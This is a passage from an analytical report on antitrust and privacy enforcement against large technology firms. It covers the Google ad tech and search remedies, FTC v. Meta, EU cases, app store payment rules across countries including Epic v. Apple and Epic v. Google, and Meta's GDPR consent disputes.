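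The government asked the court to make Google sell its ad exchange, AdX, within twelve months and publish the code that picks the winning ad. If competition did not recover, Google would also have to sell the rest of its ad server, DFP. On 2 September 2026 Brinkema rejected all three proposals and accepted most of the proposed conduct rules. The main rules, according to *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad* (Montoya, 2026), require DFP to work with rival exchanges as well as it does with AdX and bar Google's buying tool for smaller advertisers from favouring AdX. The rules last six years, the term Google wanted.

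In December 2025, Google dropped pricing rules, introduced in 2019, that had stopped publishers from setting different minimum prices for different buyers. It did so without a court order, just under three years after the suit was filed. PPC Land attributes the change to antitrust pressure, which seems likely because Google had offered regulators much the same change a month earlier.

It is too soon to look for the lawsuit's effects on the market. Google's revenue from ads on other companies' websites fell 4% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. People could later mistake that decline for a result of the lawsuit, but PPC Land attributes it to changes in web traffic.

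The litigation continues. Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'* refers to an appeal by Google, and Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal* reports that the government may challenge the court's refusal to order a breakup. Publishers and rival exchanges are also suing for damages. A New York court has ruled that they don't have to prove Google's conduct again, only their own losses.

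### Meta

Facebook, now Meta, bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, allowed both purchases. In December 2020 it sued to undo them, arguing that Meta had bought the two companies to remove competitors. Judge James Boasberg dismissed the original complaint in 2021 but let an amended one proceed. The trial began in April 2025.

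In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled that the FTC had failed to prove that Meta still had a monopoly, because TikTok and YouTube competed with it. The court ordered no remedy, so Meta kept Instagram and WhatsApp.

The delay helped Meta because the FTC had to prove a monopoly at the time of trial, and TikTok did not yet exist when Meta bought Instagram. According to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026), Meta says posts by friends make up less than 15% of Facebook's feed and 5% of Instagram's. It argues from these figures that it no longer runs the kind of friends-and-family network that the FTC says it monopolised. MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) reports that the FTC is asking the D.C. Circuit to reinstate the suit.

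### Google in Europe

In July 2026 one court, the Stockholm Patent and Market Court, found that Google's 2017 auction had not ended the abuse in Google Shopping, and ordered Google to pay damages to Klarna, which owns a comparison service. The judgment is first-instance, but it supports the rivals' account and comes from a court with no stake in the Commission's reputation.

In the Android case, Google had required phone manufacturers that wanted its Play Store to also install its search app and Chrome, and it had paid some of them not to install any other search engine. The European Commission opened proceedings in April 2015 and fined Google in July 2018. In October 2018, Google changed its European contracts so that manufacturers could license the Play Store without the search app, but they had to pay up to $40 per device for Google's apps. Google then offered separate payments to manufacturers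 that still installed its search app and Chrome.

A manufacturer that used the new freedom therefore gave up money. Google later added a screen that lets users choose a search engine, and researchers have measured the effects of such screens in experiments. Google's share of mobile search in Europe has stayed above 90%. The General Court upheld most of the decision in 2022. Google appealed to the Court of Justice, and in June 2025 an adviser to the judges recommended that they reject the appeal.

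The Commission's ad tech case covers much the same conduct as the American one. In September 2025 the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion and ordered it to stop favouring its own services. *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* (Constantin, 2026) reports the Commission's preliminary view that only selling part of the business would resolve Google's conflicts of interest. In November 2025 Google refused to sell and offered changes to its products instead. The Commission asked other companies to comment on that offer, and Google asked the General Court to annul the September decision.

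### Why judges have refused breakups

The D.C. Circuit's 2001 Microsoft ruling shaped both Google decisions. The court held that judges should order breakups only "with great caution", because their long-term effects are uncertain. It also said a breakup requires clearer proof than conduct rules do that the illegal conduct caused the monopoly.

Mehta found that the case for selling Chrome did not meet this standard. Google had gained its position partly through a better product and sustained investment, and after two trials he could not attribute enough of its dominance to the illegal contracts. Those contracts covered other companies' browsers and phones, and Google had not broken the law by owning Chrome. The plaintiffs' economist expected a sale to move only about 7% of the market to rivals. The case concerned only the American market, but more than 80% of Chrome's users live outside the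 US.

He also doubted that the sale would work. Chrome depends on Google's systems for account sign-in, security, data storage and updates, and engineers testified that a buyer would struggle to recreate those systems. AT&T's local companies did not have this problem because each already ran its own network.

Mehta wrote that generative AI had "changed the course of" the search case. No witness at the first trial had described AI chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the remedies hearing did. Google argued that the market was competitive enough to need little intervention. Mehta agreed that AI could transform the market but noted that it had not yet done so, and concluded that ending exclusive contracts would not be enough to restore competition. He also extended the ban on exclusive contracts to Google's AI products to keep its dominance in search from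 spreading to them. He did not rely on AI competition in refusing to order a sale of Chrome.

Brinkema gave AI more weight, although she thought it had so far changed advertising technology less than search. TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law* reports that she called a sale of the ad exchange "neither realistic nor needed" and warned that changes from AI could overtake a long effort to break up the business.

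She also had practical objections. No buyer had committed to the exchange, and Digiday reported that she had wondered aloud whether a purchase by Microsoft would trigger its own antitrust review. A breakup would probably be delayed for years while Google appealed, whereas conduct rules could take effect within a year. She also accepted Google's legal argument that courts do not use divestiture to remedy tying. According to Google, the government's own economist testified that a sale would be unnecessary if conduct rules were well written and enforced.

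Montoya objects that potential buyers could hardly commit before inspecting the business. The separation also appeared more practical than Google claimed, because internal documents at the remedies trial showed that Google had itself studied shutting down AdX and publishing the ad server's auction code.

The main doubt about Brinkema's approach is that conduct rules can start quickly without working quickly. According to the Stockholm court, this happened in Google Shopping. In its ad tech decision, the Commission concluded that conduct rules would not be enough, because Google had repeatedly altered its practices to avoid detection while keeping their effects. Brinkema heard similar evidence and gave it less weight. Her order has a monitor and more detailed requirements than the 2017 Google Shopping decision, so it may work better.

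### Whether the Microsoft suit made room for Google

Google was founded in September 1998, four months after the government sued Microsoft. People who credit the suit with helping Google, such as the legal scholar Tim Wu, point out that most people in the early 2000s reached Google through Internet Explorer. Microsoft could have made Google hard to reach or slow to load, much as it had obstructed Netscape. They argue that it held back because the government and the court were watching. Bill Gates said in 2019 that the case had distracted Microsoft and that without it people would be using Windows phones instead of Android, though he had reason to blame the case because the alternative explanation is bad management.

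Manne and Auer counter in *Antitrust Dystopia and Antitrust Nostalgia* that the Microsoft remedies were relatively weak and that the company lost its hold on the market for other reasons. They add that if the threat of prosecution was enough to restrain Microsoft, it should also restrain today's technology firms without new laws. Later events give little support to that claim, since Google kept signing exclusive contracts for years after the Microsoft judgment.

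Wu's side mostly credits the lawsuit rather than the decree, so the weakness of the remedies does not disprove their view. The lawsuit could have made executives cautious from 1998, four years before the decree began, and Microsoft could have held back for fear of a second case.

The evidence is mixed on whether the Microsoft suit helped Google. In 2007 Google complained that the search tool built into Windows Vista put competing tools at a disadvantage, and Microsoft agreed to change it under the decree's supervision. The decree therefore restrained Microsoft for Google's benefit, but only over a minor product. But Internet Explorer sent address-bar searches to Microsoft's own search engine during the years when Google grew fastest. This ordinary steering clearly did not stop Google, so the suit mattered only if it prevented Microsoft from doing something harsher.

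Microsoft's internal records from 1998 to about 2006 would be the best evidence of whether the suit made a difference. If Microsoft's lawyers blocked serious plans to obstruct Google, it did. If managers never considered such plans, or rejected them because users would have switched browsers, the suit probably did not matter. Researchers could also compare how Microsoft treated rivals protected by the decree with how it treated similar unprotected ones. Its conduct after the decree expired in 2011 is a weaker test, because phones had already reduced the importance of Windows.

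The suit probably made Microsoft more careful, but nobody has shown that Google needed that restraint to succeed. In a base rate, the case should count as a formal change and as a change in practice for computer makers, but its effect on the wider market should be recorded as unknown.

### What these cases can and cannot show

Case histories are useful for showing how a practice survives. The payments for default search placement survived because partners relied on the income, and Meta's acquisitions survived because the market changed before the trial. A table of outcomes would record only that the government failed to get the remedy it wanted in both cases. A single case can also disprove a sweeping claim, as the AT&T breakup did for the claim that a government cannot break up a company whose service almost everyone uses.

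These nine cases are poor evidence of how often regulation reverses entrenched practices. They are famous because they were large and bitterly fought, while many smaller disputes were settled quietly. They are also not independent, because five concern Google, and Brinkema deferred to Mehta's decision, which relied on the Microsoft ruling. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports that US agencies have failed in all three recent attempts to break up technology companies. That record is less informative than three independent defeats would be, and appeals could still change it. Trials against Amazon and Apple are also still to come.

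The judges' legal reasons apply less to legislation. Mehta and Brinkema had to fit each remedy to a proven violation, but a legislature could limit which AI models a company may train without proving that the company had broken any law. The judges' practical concerns would still come up. Lawmakers would hear from businesses that depend on the company's products, and the company could argue that the technology will change before the rules take effect.

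## App store payment rules compared across countries

Apple and Google control the software on almost every smartphone outside China, and each runs the main store where its users download apps. Since 2021, lawmakers, regulators and courts in at least six places have acted against nearly the same payment rules at one or both companies. Because the companies and rules are roughly the same in each case but the legal route differs, it is easier to see how the route affects the result.

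Apple and Google took a commission of up to 30% on digital goods sold inside apps, such as a subscription or a costume for a game character, and collected it by requiring developers to use the store's own payment system. Apple also banned "buttons, external links, or other calls to action" that pointed users to another way to pay, and barred developers from emailing customers about lower prices at addresses obtained through the app. Lawyers call this an anti-steering rule. Apple kept rival app stores off the iPhone. Google allowed them on Android phones, but users had to find them on the web and click through security warnings.

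The App Store's payment rules reinforced each other. A developer who sold through its own website paid a few percent to a card processor and could afford to charge less, but customers inside the app could not learn about the lower price. Bloomberg Government's *Apple Dealt Stinging Court Defeat on App Store Sales Commissions* puts the App Store's revenue in the double-digit billions of dollars a year.

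### Seven attempts in six places

The trigger in this table is the date a law was enacted or entered into force, a regulator issued an order, or a plaintiff sued.

| Place and route | Trigger | First formal change | First working change | Fee that remained on outside payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, law | August 2021 | December 2021 (Google), June 2022 (Apple) | Not established | 26% |
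| Netherlands, order on dating apps (Apple) | August 2021 | January 2022 | Not established | 27% |
| EU, Digital Markets Act (Apple) | November 2022 | March 2024 | April 2024 for rival stores, disputed for payments | Up to 20% since June 2025 |
| Japan, smartphone law (Apple) | June 2024 | December 2025 | Not established | 21% in the app, 15% through a link |
| UK, digital markets law | May 2024 | None on payments by February 2026 | None by February 2026 | No payment rule yet |
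| US, Epic v. Apple | August 2020 | January 2024 | May 2025 | 27%, then zero from April 2025 |
| US, Epic v. Google | August 2020 | October 2025 | July 2026 for rival stores, with obstacles | No cap in the order |

South Korea was the first country to ban large app stores from forcing developers to use the store's payment system, but the law did not regulate the commission. Google and Apple both let developers choose another system and cut the commission on those sales from 30% to 26%. In October 2023 the Korean regulator proposed fining the two companies a total of 68 billion won, about $50 million, but two years later it had not imposed the fines.

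The Dutch competition authority acted only on dating apps, after complaints from companies including Match Group, which owns Tinder. It ordered Apple to let these apps use other payment systems or pay €5 million for each week it failed to comply, up to €50 million. Apple announced a change in January 2022, but the authority rejected the conditions attached to it, and the penalties reached the maximum after ten weeks. In June 2022 the authority accepted revised terms that still included a 27% commission.

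By October 2022, only one developer had signed up for Apple's Korean and Dutch programmes combined, according to testimony in a US ruling reprinted in Apple's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026). Both cases therefore count as formal changes, but there is no sign of a working change in that period, at least for Apple.

The EU regulated Apple's App Store through both ordinary competition law and the Digital Markets Act. In March 2024, five years after Spotify complained, the European Commission fined Apple €1.8 billion under competition law for stopping music apps from advertising cheaper subscriptions available elsewhere. The duties in the Digital Markets Act took effect the same month. Apple then allowed rival stores on European iPhones, and the first opened in April. It also introduced a Core Technology Fee of €0.50 for each yearly installation beyond the first million, which a developer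 could owe even when the app came from a rival store.

The Act's steering rule requires gatekeepers to let developers promote outside offers free of charge. The Commission found in April 2025 that Apple's restrictions violated this rule and fined it €500 million, about 0.15% of its annual revenue. Apple appealed, and in June it replaced its terms with new charges on outside sales totaling up to 20%. The Commission's 2026 fine on Google also covered steering in the Play Store.

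Japan's law gave the companies eighteen months to prepare. Apple opened the iPhone there to other app stores and payment systems in December 2025, the month the law took full effect. Apple set a standard commission of 21% on sales through another payment system inside an app, 15% on sales through a link to a website, and 5% on sales in apps from rival stores. Epic Games, which makes *Fortnite*, called the terms obstruction and kept the game off iPhones in Japan.

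The UK has moved more slowly on payments. Its law lets the Competition and Markets Authority set tailored rules for firms it has designated, and it designated Apple and Google in October 2025. The first promises they made to the regulator, in February 2026, covered matters such as app review and search ranking and did not change the commission. A private class action on behalf of British users has gone further, with the Competition Appeal Tribunal finding in October 2025 that Apple had overcharged. The claim is worth up to £1.5 billion, but paying damages would not require Apple to change its rules.

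The laws produced formal changes in 4 to 18 months, compared with 41 and 62 months for the American suits. Some of that gap comes from the choice of starting date. The Korean and Japanese parliaments had studied the problem before they voted, and the Dutch authority began investigating in April 2019, 33 months before its order produced a formal change. That is fairly close to the 41 months in Epic v. Apple.

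### Epic v. Apple

In August 2020 Epic added its own, cheaper payment option to *Fortnite*, knowing this broke its contracts. Apple and Google removed the game, and Epic sued both companies the same day.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled in September 2021 that Apple had not violated federal antitrust law, but that its anti-steering rule broke California's unfair competition law by keeping users from learning about lower prices. Her one-page injunction barred Apple from prohibiting links and buttons to other ways to pay. It did not mention commissions, and Apple had never charged a commission on purchases made outside an app.

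An appeals court suspended the injunction in December 2021 and upheld it in April 2023. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 16 January 2024, and Apple announced its compliance the same day. It removed the ban on links to developers' websites and introduced a commission of 27% (12% for some developers) on anything a user bought there within seven days of tapping a link. The link could appear only once in an app, in a format Apple specified, and never on the pages where users chose what to buy.

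Apple now took $2.70 from a $10 purchase made through a link, compared with $3.00 from one made inside the app. The developer had to cover payment processing with the 30-cent difference. The dating company Bumble had told Apple in May 2023 that processing cost more than that, and Apple's own figures from February 2023 pointed to the same conclusion. A developer would therefore earn less from a sale through a link than from one inside the app.

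In March 2024, Epic asked the judge to hold Apple in contempt for disobeying a court order. Hearings that May made her suspicious, and she ordered Apple to hand over its internal documents. They showed that in May 2023 Apple had compared two plans, one with no commission but restrictions on where links could appear, and one with a 27% commission and no such restrictions. Apple's final plan included both the 27% commission and the restrictions.

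Phil Schiller, an Apple executive who had sat through the trial and read the whole ruling, doubted that the injunction allowed a fee, while finance chief Luca Maestri wanted 27%. Notes for a June 2023 meeting that both men attended with chief executive Tim Cook included a prediction of "very little developer adoption" with a discount of three points. Cook sided with Maestri in July. Another executive later testified that Apple had not chosen the fee until the day it announced it, and the judge called this testimony a lie under oath.

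On 30 April 2025 Gonzalez Rogers held Apple in contempt, banned it from charging any fee on purchases made outside an app, and referred the matter to prosecutors for a possible criminal case. Her ruling, quoted in Daily Journal's *Judge bars Apple from taking fees on out of app purchases*, called Apple's belief that she would tolerate such conduct "a gross miscalculation". Developers could now send customers to their own websites without paying Apple, and several large ones soon did. This was the first change that worked in practice, and it came almost five years after the suit and more than three and a half years after the injunction.

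The appeals court upheld the contempt finding in December 2025 but reversed the permanent ban on any fee because it considered the ban punitive. It held that the original injunction barred only a "prohibitive" commission, meaning one high enough to defeat the purpose of the links, and told Gonzalez Rogers to work out what Apple could charge.

Apple took the contempt finding to the Supreme Court. According to the court's official record of the case, *Apple Inc., Petitioner v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026), the justices agreed on 30 June 2026 to decide whether a court can punish a company for violating the "spirit" of an injunction that does not mention the conduct in dispute. They declined to review Apple's other complaint, that a suit by a single developer should not have produced an order protecting millions of others.

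On 11 August the judge refused to wait for the Supreme Court before setting a fee, and gave Apple about a day to submit evidence. Apple objected in its *Application Directed to the Honorable Elena Kagan to Stay Lower-Court Proceedings* (2026) that it would have to justify its prices while labelled in contempt, and reveal sensitive business information. Justice Elena Kagan paused the proceedings for a day, then rejected the request on 13 August. Apple proposed a 15% commission the same day, according to Law360's *Supreme Court's Apple App Store Pause Lifted After 24 Hours*.

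The Supreme Court will hear the case on Monday 11 January 2027 (Supreme Court, *For the Session Beginning January 11, 2027*, 2026). Holt expected a ruling by June 2027 (*The Supreme Court will hear an appeal in the long-running case*, 2026). A win for Apple would remove the contempt finding on the fee, but the judge could still try to amend the injunction to cover commissions. For a base rate, this case counts as a change that has taken effect but could still be reversed.

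### Epic v. Google

Epic did better against Google, although Android had always been more open than the iPhone. In December 2023 a jury unanimously found that Google held an illegal monopoly over the distribution of Android apps. Android's openness helped Epic at trial, because Google had paid or pressured phone makers and developers to keep rival stores from growing, and those deals gave the jury specific conduct to judge. Apple had needed no such deals because it did not allow other stores.

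In October 2024, Judge James Donato issued an injunction requiring Google to let developers use and advertise other payment systems, to carry rival app stores inside its Play Store, and to give those stores access to its full catalogue of apps. Google lost its appeal in July 2025 and changed its American payment rules that October, after the Supreme Court refused to suspend the injunction.

A week later Google and Epic asked Donato to replace the injunction with a settlement. Google would have lowered its fees and made it easier to install approved rival stores around the world, and in return would not have had to carry them in the Play Store. *Android's biggest store-within-a-store shakeup starts next week* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that the two companies had also agreed on an $800 million business partnership. A private plaintiff can make such a deal even though the injunction also protects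 every other developer, but the judge must approve any change to the order. The companies withdrew the proposal in July 2026.

Google began carrying rival stores on 22 July 2026, almost six years after the suit. It charges each store $5,000 a year for security and policy reviews. Developers' apps appear in the rival stores automatically unless they opt out, so a new store does not have to negotiate with thousands of developers before it opens.

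Three weeks later Donato checked how well this worked. *Judge orders Google to make rival app stores easy to install* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Epic's lawyer searched the Play Store for "store for apps" in the courtroom and got only physical shops, including Walmart. Someone who did find a rival store had to press "View" before an "Install" button appeared, a step ordinary apps do not require. Donato gave Google a week to remove the obstacles. He wanted the search to work for every variation that was "even only 70 percent properly phrased".

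Correcting Google's failure to comply took three weeks, compared with fifteen months in Apple's case. Donato's order specified what Google had to build, so Epic could demonstrate the failure on a phone. The dispute with Apple was about a fee that the injunction had not mentioned and what executives had been thinking. Google also benefited from the slow start, because the order to carry rival stores, as issued, was to expire in November 2027. If that date holds, Google will have carried them for about fifteen of the intended thirty-six months.

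### What delay was worth to Apple

Gonzalez Rogers concluded that for Apple, "delay equaled profits". Her ruling contains enough information to check this roughly. Delay pays when

*monthly profit kept × months gained > chance of a penalty × size of the penalty*

In May 2023, Apple estimated that free links with restricted placement would cost it hundreds of millions to billions of dollars in revenue, depending on how many customers used them. It estimated that the 27% plan would cost it tens of millions. The court redacted the exact figures, and the ruling does not give the period they cover. The calculation below assumes they are yearly and uses round numbers within each range. It treats lost revenue as lost profit because Apple's costs barely fall when a customer pays elsewhere.

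| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of free links | $300 million | $1 billion |
| Yearly cost of links with a 27% fee | $50 million | $50 million |
| Profit kept per month by charging the fee | $21 million | $79 million |
| Profit kept from 17 January 2024 to 30 April 2025 (15.4 months) | $320 million | $1.2 billion |

If Apple thought it had a 50% chance of being punished, the 27% fee was worth charging unless the penalty would exceed $640 million in the low case or $2.4 billion in the high case. The judge did not fine Apple for those fifteen months. In a civil contempt case, a judge can mainly enforce compliance and compensate the other side, so the firm keeps most of what it earned in the meantime.

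The hearings stopped for about nine months, from May 2024 to February 2025, while the parties fought over documents. Apple had claimed legal privilege, the right to keep communications with lawyers secret, over more than a third of the relevant documents. It later withdrew about 42% of those claims. Under the high estimate, nine months were worth about $700 million.

Apple gained even more time from its first appeal, which suspended the injunction for 25 months. At $1 billion a year, the delay saved Apple about $2.1 billion. A court cannot punish a company for appealing, so Apple risked almost no penalty for this delay. Heavier fines for disobeying an injunction would not change that, but a court could refuse to suspend its order during the appeal.

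The ban on any fee was a penalty too, because the appeals court has since said that Apple may charge something. If Apple had chosen a 10% fee in January 2024 and the judge had accepted it, customers in the high case would have moved about $3.3 billion of purchases a year outside the app (the amount on which Apple would have earned $1 billion at 30%), and the fee would have brought in $28 million a month. The 27% plan earned Apple $51 million a month more than that for 15.4 months, or about $790 million in total. The ban then cost Apple $28 million a month, or about $430 million by mid-August 2026, another 15.4 months later, which left it roughly $360 million ahead. The actual gain was probably smaller, because a 10% fee would have kept some customers inside the app.

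Since the contempt ruling, delay has cost Apple money in the US. Apple still tried to postpone the hearing on a permitted fee, so short-term revenue alone cannot explain its delays. It gave a likely reason in a filing quoted by Scarcella (2026): "Regulators around the world are watching this case" to see what commission it may charge. If the US rate is low, regulators could impose a similar one abroad, where sales are much larger. The same concern may explain why Apple let the Dutch penalty reach €50 million over ten weeks, probably far more than it earned from Dutch dating apps in that time.

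These estimates cover one company and one rule, and different round-number assumptions can change the result several-fold. The penalty figures also omit legal costs, damage to Apple's reputation and the risk of prosecution. Under every set of assumptions, though, the penalties regulators imposed look small. The Korean regulator proposed to fine Apple about 20 billion won, or $15 million, which is less than one month of the low US estimate.

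### Security and property

Both companies defend their rules as protection for users. Apple told the court that a link to an outside payment page is riskier when it appears beside Apple's own purchase button, because users might confuse the two and fall for fraud. Judge Gonzalez Rogers rejected this argument, reasoning that Apple reviews every link before it allows the app into the store and that a link is equally safe on any page. She also found no internal document from the time that supported the security explanation, but many that discussed revenue.

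That answer is enough to reject the placement rules, but it leaves the general question open. A store that checks apps can catch some malicious ones, and each additional store or payment page adds a place where checks can fail. Donato partly accepted this. The injunction lets Google screen rival stores and the apps they offer if it shows that its requirements are necessary and narrowly drawn. The extra taps failed because they slowed users down without checking anything, and Donato said one banner was friction with "no purpose whatsoever".

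Apple's second defence is that the commission pays for the use of its property. *Fortnite* on an iPhone uses Apple's screen, chips and development tools, whichever company processes the payment. Apple therefore describes the link fee as compensation for intellectual property. The judge had agreed in 2021 that Apple could charge for a licence, but she did not accept that this justified 30%, because Apple had never tied the rate to the value of its technology and had set it early on as a gamble.

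Apple still had no such calculation in June 2023. An internal email described the team as struggling to find "ironclad pricing rationales" for a lower rate and said that a lower rate "just makes us less money". A report by the consultancy Analysis Group valued Apple's platform technology at up to 30% of a developer's revenue. Apple witnesses said the fee was based on that report, but it was dated January 2024, six months after the decision, and the judge concluded that Apple had used it to justify the fee after the fact.

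The property argument has nonetheless partly succeeded, because the appeals court ruled that Apple could seek some payment. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Amicus Brief* had objected that the contempt order set a price of zero without the economic analysis that price-setting requires. In 2021 Gonzalez Rogers had limited her order to the anti-steering rule, partly to avoid managing Apple's business. Because she did not set a price, Apple chose one that made the links useless. Five years later she was deciding the price herself.

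### Why the fee survived in some places and fell in others

Apple charged nearly the same fee wherever an order removed a contractual ban without addressing the price. The fee was 26% in South Korea, where the order came from parliament, 27% in the Netherlands, where it came from a regulator, and 27% in the US, where it came from a judge. Fees fell further where the authority had power over them. They are lower in the EU, where the law requires Apple to let developers direct users to outside offers without charge, and they disappeared in the US once the judge banned them.

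Timing could also explain why Apple's terms differ between countries, since South Korea and the Netherlands acted first and Apple may have conceded more as pressure grew. But Apple announced its 27% American link fee on January 16, 2024, and only nine days later announced new European terms with a standard commission of 17% before other charges. The same executives faced the same worldwide pressure in both weeks, so the difference probably reflects the broader duties and larger potential fines in the European law. The Core Technology Fee complicates the comparison, because the European terms could cost more for a popular free app.

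In the US and the EU, the first round of compliance was not enough. Links became worth using in the US only after the contempt ruling, Google's search and installation screens changed only after a hearing, and Apple rewrote its European steering terms after the fine. The Korean regulator never completed its second round, and the 26% fee stayed in place. Forecasts should therefore include the time an authority needs to check the first response and correct it, which was between three weeks and fifteen months in these cases and longer where the process was never completed.

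Apple was choosing one policy for the world and adjusting it by country, so the seven cases in the table provide about as much evidence as two or three independent ones. Three days after the American injunction, Apple held a meeting about South Korea's law, and the notes include the question of how the judge's opinion would affect a Korean commission. An executive acknowledged in testimony in February 2025 that one risk Apple had seen in allowing links without a fee in the United States was that fees would become harder to defend elsewhere. The connection between countries could also speed up change, because every other regulator could use a fee set by an American court as a starting point.

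## Privacy law on tracking, face recognition and children's data

Unlike the developers in the app store cases, who knew what Apple's rules cost them, people usually don't notice when a company collects their data unlawfully. Most privacy complaints therefore come from campaign groups, and checking whether a company has obeyed an order often requires technical tests.

### Meta's advertising in Europe

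Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising. It chooses which ads to show people based on what they do on Facebook and Instagram and on data from other companies' websites and apps. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, requires Meta to have a legal ground for using this data. The law lists six, and Meta has claimed three: the user's consent, the need to carry out a contract with the user, and "legitimate interests" that the user's rights do not outweigh.

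As the law took effect, Meta (then Facebook) stopped relying on consent and wrote personalised advertising into its terms of service. It argued that personalised ads were part of the product users had signed up for, so it needed no separate permission. The ads themselves did not change. The same day, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed complaints over Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, objecting that users had to accept the terms or leave.

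The cases went to Ireland, where Meta has its European headquarters. In October 2021 the Irish Data Protection Commission circulated a draft decision that accepted the contract argument and proposed a fine of up to €36 million for giving users unclear information. Other national regulators objected, and the European Data Protection Board, on which they all sit, overruled the Irish commission in December 2022. In its final decisions on Facebook and Instagram, dated 31 December 2022, the commission rejected the contract argument and fined Meta a total of €390 million. In a third decision, in January 2023, it fined WhatsApp €5.5 million.

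noyb had also complained about Google on that first day in May 2018. The French regulator handled that complaint alone and fined Google €50 million in under eight months. Meta's case took 55 months, partly because Ireland needed the agreement of regulators who thought it too lenient.

Ireland gave Meta three months to comply. In April 2023 Meta made another formal change, claiming legitimate interests as its legal basis and adding a form for users who objected. In July the Court of Justice, in a case about a 2019 German order, ruled out almost all personalised advertising without consent. Norway's regulator then temporarily banned the practice and fined Meta one million kroner (about $100,000) a day while it continued. Meta announced in August that it would ask for consent, and in October the European Data Protection Board extended the ban across Europe.

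In November 2023 Meta gave users a way to refuse full use of their data for the first time, but they had to pay at least €9.99 a month for a version without ads. This model is known as pay-or-consent. A year later Meta cut the price and added a free option with "less personalised" ads. According to *Users still stuck in the mud* (2026), an analysis by the European consumer organisation BEUC, users saw that option only on a later screen, after a message telling them they were "all set". BEUC thinks most users never reached that screen.

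The Digital Markets Act also requires consent before a gatekeeper combines personal data across services. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million under that law for the 2023 offer, without ruling on the 2024 version. The fine equaled about half a day of Meta's worldwide revenue. In June, after Meta proposed only limited changes, the Commission warned it of possible daily fines, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. The Act allows daily fines of up to 5% of average daily turnover, or about $22 million for Meta, which would add up to the April fine in ten days.

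In December 2025 Meta promised to let users choose between fully personalised ads and ads based on less data, both free. The European Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025) called this the first such choice on Meta's social networks, which implies that the Commission did not regard the 2024 option as a real choice. Meta began showing users the new options in January 2026.

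| Date | Meta's ground or offer | Years since complaint | Grade reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | Contract | 0 | Formal change |
| April 2023 | Legitimate interests, with an objection form | 4.9 | Formal change |
| November 2023 | Consent, or a paid version without ads | 5.4 | Formal change |
| November 2024 | Adds free, less personalised ads on a later screen | 6.5 | Formal change, working change doubtful |
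| January 2026 | New free choice between more and less personalised ads | 7.7 | Working change disputed |

BEUC acknowledges that Meta removed the "all set" screen but argues that users lack a free choice. The first screen still asks only whether they want ads or a paid subscription. People who choose less personalised ads get breaks that interrupt their browsing, and BEUC says a lack of data does not make these breaks necessary. Meta also seems to have carried over each user's earlier setting, so anyone who missed the option in 2024 probably starts with full personalisation.

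BEUC campaigns on this issue, but defaults strongly affect a choice that most people make in seconds. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026) reports that at some gatekeepers more than 45% of users refuse to let the company combine their data, and in some situations up to 90% refuse. If Meta's screens are equally neutral, a large share of its users should choose the less personalised ads. The Commission planned to collect figures on uptake once Meta had fully introduced the new model. Meta has appealed against the 2025 decision.

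The case has not yet visibly changed the market. In October 2025, Meta warned investors that further demands from the Commission could have "a significant negative impact on our European revenue" (Meta, 2025). In its July 2026 legal warning, Meta mentioned cases about young users and no longer mentioned European ads (Meta, 2026). According to PPC Land, Meta's average price per ad in Europe rose 19% in the third quarter of 2025, after the fine but before the new screens. Worldwide revenue was still growing by 26% a year later (Meta, 2026), although better ad technology could be hiding a modest loss in Europe.

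### How long complaints take and how they end

The campaign group noyb calculated in January 2025, from official figures, that national regulators in Europe imposed fines in 1.3% of their privacy cases from 2018 to 2023. That understates how often regulators act, because they can also issue reprimands and orders, and many complaints are minor or unfounded. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, another campaign group, counted 159 enforcement measures in cross-border cases up to late 2022, of which 64% were reprimands and at most 36% were orders, fines or bans.

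Regulators are slow as well. In May 2023 noyb reported that about 86% of its more than 800 complaints still had no decision. It had filed hundreds of them within the previous two years, so many of the undecided cases could still succeed. It also picks harder targets than the average complainant. A law the EU adopted in November 2025 will generally give the lead regulator 15 months to investigate a cross-border case, or up to 27 months if it is complex. Ireland's regulator took 41 months to produce its draft decision on Meta. The new limits apply from 2027 and do not cover the time courts take afterwards.

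The threat of a complaint sometimes works faster. In 2021 noyb sent draft complaints to more than 500 companies about their cookie banners, the notices that ask visitors to accept tracking. Within a month the companies had fixed 42% of the violations, but 82% of the companies still had at least one left.

### What websites and apps do after a refusal

Researchers check compliance with a crawler, a program that visits thousands of websites, clicks the buttons on their cookie banners and records the cookies the sites then set. Cookies are small files that can identify a browser when it returns. By testing whether a refusal stops the tracking, researchers can directly measure changes in what websites do.

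*Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?* (Matte, Bielova and Santos, 2020) examined 560 European websites in detail and found at least one suspected violation on 54%. *Automating Cookie Consent and GDPR Violation Detection* (Bollinger and colleagues, 2022) covered almost 30,000 sites and found a potential violation on 94.7%. The second figure is higher partly because that study checked for more kinds of violation, including cookies listed under the wrong purpose. It found that 21.3% of sites set cookies the visitor had refused.

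Both studies looked only at sites that used certain banner systems. Bouhoula and colleagues (2024) avoided this restriction in *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance*, which covered 97,000 sites popular in the EU. Among sites that let visitors refuse, 65.4% probably collected data despite a refusal. This figure is uncertain because software guessed each cookie's purpose, and some guesses will be wrong. The samples and definitions differ too much for these studies to show whether compliance is improving.

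California requires companies covered by its privacy law to obey Global Privacy Control, a browser signal that users can turn on to tell every site not to sell or share their data. *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time* (Hausladen et al., 2025) tested more than 11,000 sites and found that fewer than half of those that appeared to be covered fully recorded the opt-out. Consumer Reports found better compliance in April 2025, when 12 of the 40 online retailers it tested (30%) appeared to ignore the signal. Its sample was small and made up of well-known companies, which have more to fear from regulators.

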